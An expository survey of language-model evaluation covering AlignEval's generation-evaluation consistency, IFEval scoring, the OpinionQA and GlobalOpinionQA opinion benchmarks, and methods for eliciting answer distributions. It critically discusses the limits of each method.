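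Generation-evaluation consistency is a property of a group of models. Earlier researchers studied whether a single model is consistent with itself, for example whether it accepts its own solution to a mathematics problem when asked to check it, and found that models often are not. Generation-evaluation consistency can be high even when individual models are inconsistent in this way, as long as the models in the group that write better responses also judge responses better.

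Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-4o mini, in two ways, using GPT-4o as the reference judge. For the first ranking, each model answered the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline, in both orders, and the models were ranked by win rate. For the second, the 15 models judged the same pairs and were ranked by how well they agreed with GPT-4o.

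The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two judges pick the same answer. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the share on which they would match if each picked at random but chose the baseline's answer as often as it does now. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the baseline's answer in 80% of pairs. A model that always picks the baseline agrees with GPT-4o 80% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 0.8, so its kappa is 0. A model that picks the baseline in 80% of pairs and agrees with GPT-4o 90% of the time has a $p_e$ of 0.68 and a kappa of 0.69.

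The rank correlation between how well models wrote and how well they judged was 0.839 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.971 on Arena-Hard's. It was 0.938 on WildBench, a benchmark with a more even mix of creative, factual and reasoning requests. Liu and colleagues also used each of the 15 models in turn as the reference judge. The correlations were then generally lower, at about 0.9 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 70B and far less with small models such as Llama 3 8B.

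GPT-4o determined both rankings in the main experiment, without human involvement. The 0.971 correlation therefore shows that models whose answers GPT-4o rates highly also tend to agree with its judgments. It does not show whether people like those answers.

### What the consistency filter removes

The correlations above depend on a filter. Liu and colleagues dropped every pair on which GPT-4o picked a different answer when they swapped the order of the answers. This removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval items and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard items. GPT-4o's instructions did not allow ties or explanations, so it had to pick an answer even when it had no real preference. Without the filter, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.793.

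Liu and colleagues say the filter likely removes pairs whose responses are too similar for an objective preference and pairs on which the judge is guessing. Later work supports this. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were tested on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. They matched the reference labels on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance.

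Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict when the order of the two texts was swapped for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ratings and 66% of the closest pairs. They explain that wrong verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking because, in the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap in strength between the two competitors. That gap is 0.41 for a pair that splits people 60/40, less than a fifth of the 2.20 for a pair that splits them 90/10. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of a judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs.

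The filter makes sense for ranking models, but it is more worrying if the score is supposed to reflect what people prefer. A pair can be close because readers find the two answers about equally good, or because 60% firmly prefer one and 40% firmly prefer the other. Suppose 60% prefer a reply arguing for broad expansion of car-free streets and 40% prefer one arguing for exemptions. If GPT-4o doesn't choose consistently between them, the filter removes the pair. If it reliably picks the first, the pair stays, and any model that agrees with the 40% loses points. AlignEval doesn't record the disagreement among readers in either case.

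Liu and colleagues collected no human votes on their items, so how often each of these happens can only be inferred. There is some reason to think the filter removes opinion questions disproportionately. It dropped more of AlpacaEval's prompts, which are more open-ended, and GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench were much less stable in the humanities than in mathematics.

People also disagree when the competing models differ widely in strength. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons. The majority labels of the two groups differed on 48% of items when the models were closely matched and on 51% when they were far apart. These figures depend on a rule for breaking ties within each group. Jha also measured the gap between the models overall, so individual answers from unequal models may still have been close. The filter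 probably removes many contested items and keeps many others with a single label. Checking this would require collecting several human votes on each item, kept or dropped, and comparing how the votes split.

### IFEval and the combined score

AlignEval does not evaluate what a model writes, so Liu and colleagues pair it with IFEval, which does. IFEval (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include "write more than 400 words", "use no commas" and "put the entire output in JSON format". Zhou and colleagues attached one to three instructions to each base request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

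Under strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks make the check fail. Loose scoring therefore also tries the answer without such marks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes, and accepts it if any version passes. This produces some false passes, for instance when an answer meets a word limit only after the program removes its first line.

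IFEval mostly measures whether a model follows instructions. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The scoring program only counts the words, so a short enough answer passes even if it names the wrong person.

The combined benchmark, AlignEval+, averages a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval. Liu and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking of 23 models in April 2025. They made two versions of AlignEval from 2,671 filtered Arena-Hard comparisons, one with GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers and the other with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

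| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose scoring | 0.919 | – |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude's verdicts | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4o judging answers directly | 0.911 | 0.958 |

The combined score matches Arena-Hard's without any judge fees. But IFEval accounts for most of that result, since it reaches 0.919 by itself. With only 23 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.946 is roughly 0.87 to 0.98 by the usual approximation, so the improvement over IFEval alone could be chance. Against Arena's ranking without the style correction, AlignEval+ scores 0.922 with GPT-4o's verdicts, lower than plain Arena-Hard's 0.936.

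Surprisingly, a test of commas and word counts tracks people's votes more closely than a test of judgment does. This is probably again because the models vary so widely that almost any sensible test will put a 2-billion-parameter model below Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published scores support this explanation. Among the ten models that Arena ranks highest, AlignEval's correlation with Arena falls to 0.36 with GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.47 with Claude's, and Arena-Hard's is 0.34.

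### Does judging still predict writing among strong models?

*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), a related test, shows the same pattern. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote text templates with open slots, filled each template with several sets of keywords to produce true descriptions of unrelated subjects, and graded one another's work. Nordfors scored each judge by how closely its ratings of factual accuracy followed the pattern shared by the models' ratings.

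Nordfors concludes that writing factually accurate texts and judging factual accuracy are different skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge but a middling writer, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote some of the most accurate texts but was a poor judge. Yet the published scores for the two skills have a rank correlation of 0.80 across all twelve models, which Liu and colleagues would count as fairly high consistency, and 0.33 among the top eight. The two skills were more closely related on subjective criteria such as beauty. These results suggest that judging ability is a poor guide for choosing among the best models, where developers most need one. They don't refute AlignEval, because the task is unusual and the judging scores are noisy (one judge's score fell from 4.68 to 0.01 between runs).

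Judging may not be a single skill. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on answers with planted flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest judge overall but the worst at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o mini, the weakest overall, tied for first at noticing them. The judges' scores on omissions were close together, so their exact order means little.

### One reference judge, and one correct answer

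The choice of reference judge affects the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth of the 23 models when GPT-4o is the reference judge, but first when the reference judge is the related Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same change moves an earlier version of GPT-4o from second to joint seventh. Liu and colleagues call this a self-preference bias and suggest using several reference judges. This would reduce the bias, but the benchmark would still reward agreement with models.

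AlignEval is also easy to game. A developer could raise a model's score without improving its answers by fine-tuning it to judge as GPT-4o does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard IFEval as a partial safeguard, because a model has to write something to pass it. But developers can train for IFEval too. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B for meeting such checkable constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. By then, IFEval had also become too easy to tell good models apart. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it, but leading models scored below 50% on 58 new kinds of constraint. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found that 46 models often failed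 when the prompts changed slightly.

Liu and colleagues note that the method could also use human verdicts, collected once and reused for every new model, which would remove its dependence on a model's preferences. They tested a similar approach with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, and got a lower correlation with Arena (0.813), which they attribute to less carefully chosen prompts. They kept only pairs where people had marked one answer as clearly better, so this test also excluded contested cases.

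Even with human labels, each item would have only one "better" answer, and that answer would depend on whom the developers ask. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts. MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order under either group's labels, because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places, and with twenty models the chance is almost 100%.

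## OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA: comparing models with opinion surveys

MultiPref has four labels per item, too few to show how a population divides. Opinion polls ask thousands of people the same question and record their demographics. In 2023, two studies turned such polls into tests for language models. OpinionQA covers the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA compares countries. Both studies tested models that are long obsolete, so their results are out of date, but much later work builds on their methods.

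### How OpinionQA turns a poll into a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on topics such as guns, race, privacy and family life. Pew recruits a standing panel of about 10,000 Americans by sampling postal addresses at random, and between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. Respondents fall into 60 groups according to their answers to 12 background questions about age, income, religion, political ideology and similar traits.

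One question asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Its answers, lettered A to D, are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program reads the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text. It leaves out the option of refusing to answer and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the paper's example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answers as a Democrat, and its log-probabilities for the four letters are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. That works out at 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and practically nothing for the rest. (Researchers dispute whether these probabilities are the right thing to read, since a model may answer differently when it writes freely.)

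The program then compares the model's distribution $D_1$ with a human one, $D_2$, on every question in a set $Q$:

$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $N$ is the number of answers, and $N-1$ is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because most of the answers have an order.

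A model's *representativeness* is this score when the prompt contains only the question. Santurkar and colleagues calculate it against all respondents and against each group. No model can score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree. A higher score also doesn't guarantee that a model reproduces minority answers. On the question about car-free streets, the model that answers 50/50/0 would score higher than model B, which includes the smallest group's answer.

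*Steerability* measures how well a model matches a group $G$ when the prompt names that group. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of naming it: a survey question with the answer already filled in, a short self-description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever prompt $c$ worked best:

$$S_m^G(Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{c}\,A\big(D_m(q;c),D_G(q)\big)$$

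This favors the model, because a user who didn't already know the group's answers could not tell which of the three prompts to use.

*Consistency* is the share of topics on which the model's closest group is also its closest group overall. If a model is closest to liberals overall and on 15 of the 23 topics, its consistency is 15/23, or about 0.65. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since people also hold mixed views.

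### Which Americans the models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. All nine models gave answers further from the US public's than any of the 60 groups did. Part of this difference is expected, because the public's answers include each group's. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

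The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious people. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models moved towards resemble the people OpenAI had paid to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated, with hardly any over 65. It is plausible that the raters influenced the shift, but the study did not test this.

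Every model matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The score does not correct for sampling noise, which increases the measured distance for small groups such as Mormons. Noise is unlikely to explain the result for people aged 65 and over, who are a large group.

Post-training also concentrated the answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, while people were divided. To find out which groups' most common answers these matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all the weight was on its most common answer. The model's answers were close to the sharpened versions of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. If the test had used only the most common answer,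 the model would have scored as highly representative of Democrats, although many Democrats disagree with that answer.

Steering models toward a named group helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues tried it for 22 groups on 500 divisive questions. Nearly all the models moved closer to the named group, but mostly by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched badly before were still matched worse than others. The models were also fairly inconsistent across topics in which groups they matched best. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, were closest to conservatives on religion.

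### GlobalOpinionQA and the comparison between countries

OpinionQA cannot show how a model compares with people outside the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 2,556 questions from international surveys, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and then further trained on a written list of principles.

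For each question $q$, they compared the model's probabilities $P_m$ with the shares $P_c$ of people in country $c$ who gave each answer, and averaged over $n$ questions:

$$S_{mc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big(1-\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(q),P_c(q)\big)\Big)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country strongly agreed with a statement, a model that always answered "agree" would score no better on GlobalOpinionQA than one that always answered "strongly disagree". On OpinionQA, the first model would score much higher.

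Durmus and colleagues asked the questions under three conditions. In the default condition, the prompt contained only the question, and the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers were also more concentrated than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

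In the cross-national condition, the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of the named country, but they were still far off on some questions. When the question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, naming Russia replaced one near-uniform view with another that was a stereotype. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose it. When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9%, more than twice the true share. The model gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it, and explained its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

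The linguistic condition presented the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. This did not make the model's answers more similar to those of people who speak those languages. One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. In Turkish, the model's answer favoured free speech, while 57% of Turkish respondents favoured letting the government intervene. When the prompt asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose the majority's option.

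Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is compatible with OpinionQA, which compared post-trained models with base models rather than different amounts of post-training. They acknowledge that a national average hides disagreements within a country, and they leave open what a model should do about dissent.

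### What tests on newer models found

The social slant that OpinionQA found in OpenAI's models also appears in recent models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Agreement with the models rose with education, income and political interest and was lower among religious people. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to have similar social make-ups. The pattern by age differed between models, so older people no longer fared worse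 with every model.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that the gap between religious and non-religious people may be partly explained by questions on gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. The scoring also favours models that choose the middle of the scale, because it takes the most frequent of a model's 20 answers to each question and measures its distance from each person's answer. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the midpoint scores 0.76 and one that always picks an end scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score (0.745), tended to answer at the midpoint.

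Country-level evidence is similar. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a study of ten models and 20 countries in which the models mostly took a moderate cultural position and matched the United States most closely.

Asking in another language still does little to bring models' answers closer to those of a country's people. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to those of a country's people, compared with the plain English question. Changing only the language moved three of the four models slightly further away. Asking how someone from the country would answer worked best for three models, and for GPT-5.4 it reduced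 the average distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The gains were largest on religion, while questions about trust in institutions remained difficult.

Some of the remaining distance comes from the method rather than from error, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with a whole distribution of human answers. A single answer cannot match a divided population. For the residents' 60/30/10 split on car-free streets, even the best single answer is at a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.25.

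Newer models also distort the differences between groups, though not always in the same direction. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used one of the polls in OpinionQA, a 2019 survey on economic inequality. They had three open base models and their post-trained versions write interview answers as members of six groups, then used another model to sort the answers into the poll's categories. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models were also closer to people overall, with total variation distances of 0.25 to 0.27 compared with 0.37 to 0.46, but this was at best slightly better than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.27. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 0.14, when asked to estimate the share of people giving each answer directly.

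Models sometimes get the direction of a group difference wrong. In a Pew panel that *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income. Seven models reversed this difference. The best models reproduced only about 60% of the group differences in that panel, although they did better on differences by income.

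The strongest models do well on an easier version of the task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for each question and asked them to predict how particular groups had answered. When the models predicted that a group differed from the national result, they got the direction right 87–88% of the time. Their average total variation distance was about 0.06, compared with 0.068 for a simple statistical rule based on how each group had differed in earlier surveys. Imam runs a company that sells a rival model, which did about as well on these questions.

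### Separating error in the mean from error in the spread

A single distance cannot show whether a model misjudged what people think on average or how much they disagree. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, therefore report three measures. The mean difference is the gap between the average human answer and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation difference is the model's standard deviation minus the human one, so a negative value means that the model's answers vary too little. The third measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. On the question about car-free streets, they give these results:

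| Model's answers (%) | Mean difference | Standard deviation difference | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10/0 | 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.20 |
| 30/60/10 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| 50/50/0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.10 |

The last model has the right average and the smallest Wasserstein distance, but its answers are too alike, as its standard deviation shows. The standard deviation adds little on yes-or-no questions, because the average alone determines it.

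Gong and colleagues applied these measures to 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answer 20 times as an individual member of the group. They also asked it to state in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

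When the model played individuals, the standard deviation of its answers averaged 0.42 scale points below that of human answers. Often it gave the same answer all 20 times. When it stated percentages, the standard deviation was 0.04 points too high. Stating percentages also gave the smaller mean difference in 73% of combinations and the smaller Wasserstein distance in 77%. The exceptions included questions on which nearly everyone agreed, where 20 identical answers happened to be close to the human distribution.

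The stated percentages were less accurate for conservatives than for moderates or liberals. Compared with moderates, the mean difference was higher by 0.065 for very conservative people, 0.046 for conservatives, 0.013 for very liberal people and 0.008 for liberals. Race and gender made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although the only racial categories were white and non-white.

These errors were partly predictable. A regression on the group and the question's wording explained 53% of the variation in Wasserstein distance on held-out questions, and 69% of the variation in the standard deviation difference. For the simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than guessing the average error. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions still need a survey of real people. But the study covers only one model, and the survey came out before the model's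 training data ended, so that data may include some of the results.

### Should a model match a population?

The scores in these studies rise as a model's answers get closer to people's, but whether closer is better depends on the model's purpose. If the purpose is to simulate a survey, a closer match makes the simulation more accurate. Gong and colleagues point out that fewer people are responding to polls and that some groups have become hard to reach. A model that predicted people's answers well could help, and it would also be cheap enough for local candidates and officials who cannot afford a poll. Gong and colleagues expect models to supplement surveys rather than replace them, which seems wise because current models still get the direction of some differences between groups wrong.

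The argument for matching public opinion in an assistant that answers the public's questions is that the assistant can influence its users. Santurkar and colleagues argue that a subjective question has no correct answer, so any reply, including a refusal, conveys an opinion that may shape what the user believes. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model that over-represents certain views could promote a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Wightman and colleagues add that models that agree most with educated and well-off people may reinforce the values of already privileged groups.

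These are good reasons to measure a model's slant and perhaps reduce it, but weaker reasons to copy a population's distribution of opinions, because an assistant could also avoid pushing one view by describing several.

One objection to matching is that some popular beliefs are false. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how well three models predict people's views on vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 1.62 for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. This is a serious flaw for a pollster, but it gives an assistant no reason to answer a medical question by repeating any party's beliefs in proportion to their popularity.

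Other views are harmful, such as the racist opinions that Santurkar and colleagues say a model should not match. Even when a view is neither false nor harmful, its popularity doesn't make it right. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore call their benchmark "descriptive rather than normative". A high score means that a model resembles the survey's respondents, not that their answers are a social ideal.

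It is also unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match. An assistant cannot agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and matching the national average would mean disagreeing with both. The surveys are not neutral either. Williams and colleagues note that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that Western assumptions affect its questions and how researchers interpret the answers.

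Some questions make little sense as targets for a language model. OpinionQA includes questions about how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded and about worries over debt or losing a job. A model has no home, debts or job, so a close match on these questions shows only that it can imitate respondents, not that it represents their opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about life satisfaction and health because these do not apply to a model.

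A different approach is to look for objectives that nearly everyone accepts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a process in which members of the public propose and discuss objectives for a model's behaviour, and experts then write rules to achieve them. At least 96% of the US public, give or take two points, supported the resulting objectives. This approach avoids copying false or hateful opinions. But people who agree on a general objective may still disagree about what it requires in a particular case, and the process then relies on the experts' judgment.

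Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn against optimizing for it indiscriminately. They meant it to help developers understand their models and help users notice when a group is badly represented. They argue that an exact match with the US public may be undesirable, and that a model that adapts too readily to each user's group could worsen polarization and create echo chambers. They also leave open whether multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary use. Training a model to score well could therefore correct the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D without changing the opinions in its ordinary replies.

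## Three ways to ask a model for a distribution, and why they disagree

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both read a model's answer distribution from the probabilities it gives to the option letters. Other methods can give very different results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that GPT-4's average total variation distance from people was 0.229 with one method and 0.550 with another. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better or much worse than a uniform guess depending on the method.

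### The three methods

Suppose the question about car-free streets has options A, B and C, and the residents split 60/30/10.

The standard method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If the model faithfully simulated a random resident, it would assign the option letters probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and asking it the question repeatedly would produce answers in those proportions.

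In another method, the model writes 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 members of the group had responded. The program then counts the letters. A count of 18 As, 9 Bs and 3 Cs would match the residents exactly. Meister and colleagues included this method because researchers who simulate people often need individual answers.

The last method asks the model for a verbalized distribution, such as "A: 60%, B: 30%, C: 10%", and the program uses the stated percentages as they are. A model can do well on this by estimating what a poll would find, even if it would answer A every time someone asked it the question directly.

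### The biased coin

A model can score badly because its information about a group is wrong or because it fails to turn accurate information into answers. To isolate the second problem, Meister and colleagues told GPT-4 that a coin lands heads with probability $p$ and asked for a flip. The model's probability for "H" should have been $p$, but it was often far off. When GPT-4 instead wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds in words, the results were close to $p$.

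*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave heads a probability of 67.8% when told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time. Yet for most types of distribution, the model could correctly name the type and its parameters from the prompt. A bad score from option probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a model is misinformed about a group.

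### How the benchmark works

Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku, all long superseded. Anthropic did not give users access to option probabilities, so the researchers tested its two models with only the other two methods.

Two of the three sources of questions are OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The OpinionQA set is a random 100 of its 500 most divisive questions, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people. The GlobalOpinionQA set is 100 questions on which countries disagree strongly.

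The third source, NYT Book Opinions, is new and tests whether models can predict tastes only indirectly related to politics. Meister and colleagues chose 235 books that *The New York Times* had ranked among the best of the past two decades. They paid 346 people to read summaries of 26 books each and rate how likely they were to read them on a four-point scale. Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Redeployment*, stories by a former Marine who served in Iraq, and less interested in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*.

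Meister and colleagues steered a model toward a group with either a persona prompt, which told it to answer as a member of the group, or few-shot steering, which added the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions. They chose examples whose distributions differed from one another so that the model could not just copy one.

### What the three methods found

The table gives GPT-4's average distance from the human answers for each source, averaged over the two kinds of steering.

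| Method | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | NYT Book Opinions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution | 0.180 | 0.279 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| 30 written answers | 0.221 | 0.359 | 0.254 | 0.278 |
| Option probabilities | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.666 | 0.550 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 | 0.363 |

Option probabilities did badly because GPT-4 put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Asking the models to state percentages worked best on average for all five models.

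Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and producing answers from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. With $D$ for the average distance under each method, they define it as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{D_{\text{30 answers}}}{D_{\text{verbalized}}}-1$$

For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. It was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for Opus. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap partly because its stated distributions were the least accurate of the five, at 0.291, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Opus's stated distributions were the most accurate, at 0.226. Using option probabilities instead of the 30 answers in the formula raises GPT-4's gap to 140%.

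Chance may account for part of the 21%. Even a perfect sampler would not score zero, because thirty random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

Temperature scaling can improve option probabilities. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution, so a $\tau$ of 4.6 turns 98/2 into 70/30. With scaling, GPT-4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, so its option probabilities did contain useful information about the group. But Meister and colleagues chose $\tau$ by minimizing this distance, which a researcher without survey data could not do. Scaling also hardly helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

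The averages also hide a failure on books, where GPT-4's stated percentages were slightly worse than a uniform guess. Naming the group with a persona prompt increased the distance from 0.230 to 0.248, while giving real examples reduced it to 0.208. On OpinionQA, by contrast, naming the group cut the distance from 0.400 to 0.181. Stereotypes probably explain some of the failure on books. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 12% and 33% for real Democrats. Real examples greatly reduced this error.

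Meister and colleagues conclude that steering is harder when a question touches on values only indirectly. The book data are a weak test of this because each book has only about 18 ratings per group. With 18 ratings spread over four options, even a model that knew a group's true preferences would score about 0.16, by the usual approximation for sampling noise. The best result in the benchmark was 0.207 and a uniform guess scored 0.223, which leaves little room to tell good models from bad ones.

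### How people did at the same task

Crowd workers also estimated the answer distributions for OpinionQA and the books, with four estimates per question. They did not attempt GlobalOpinionQA, because few of them would have known enough about the countries. Their average distance was 0.250. GPT-4's was 0.204 on the same questions when it stated percentages. Only GPT-3.5 did worse than the crowd workers, at 0.259.

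Meister and colleagues do not find this encouraging, since people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think. Strangers' guesses about a survey's results are not a substitute for the survey. Workers given only a group's name were hardly more accurate when they belonged to the group. On OpinionQA, their estimates were 0.297 from the truth for their own group and 0.322 for another, a difference that was not statistically significant.

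Matching the guessers is also much easier than matching a human baseline, since two samples of 100 residents answering for themselves would typically differ by only about 0.07.

### Why a list works when a single answer does not

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asked 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The model picked whichever answer was supposed to be more common, but didn't vary its answers in the requested proportions.

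The instruction made the answers less varied. GPT-4o favoured A over B by odds of several hundred to one without it, and by more than two million to one with it. Getting a 70/30 split from the higher odds would require a sampling temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Having the model first draw a random number and use it to choose didn't help either, because the numbers it drew were far from uniform. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls.

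Jang and colleagues then compared ten ways of asking, using five target distributions stated in the prompt. In eight, they asked for one answer per call, with additions such as examples, step-by-step reasoning or a warning about the bias, and the average distances from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. In the other two, they asked for a list of 20 answers or for percentages, and the average distance was 0.03 for both. Giving percentages was trivial because the prompt contained them, but the single answers were far from the target even with the same information.

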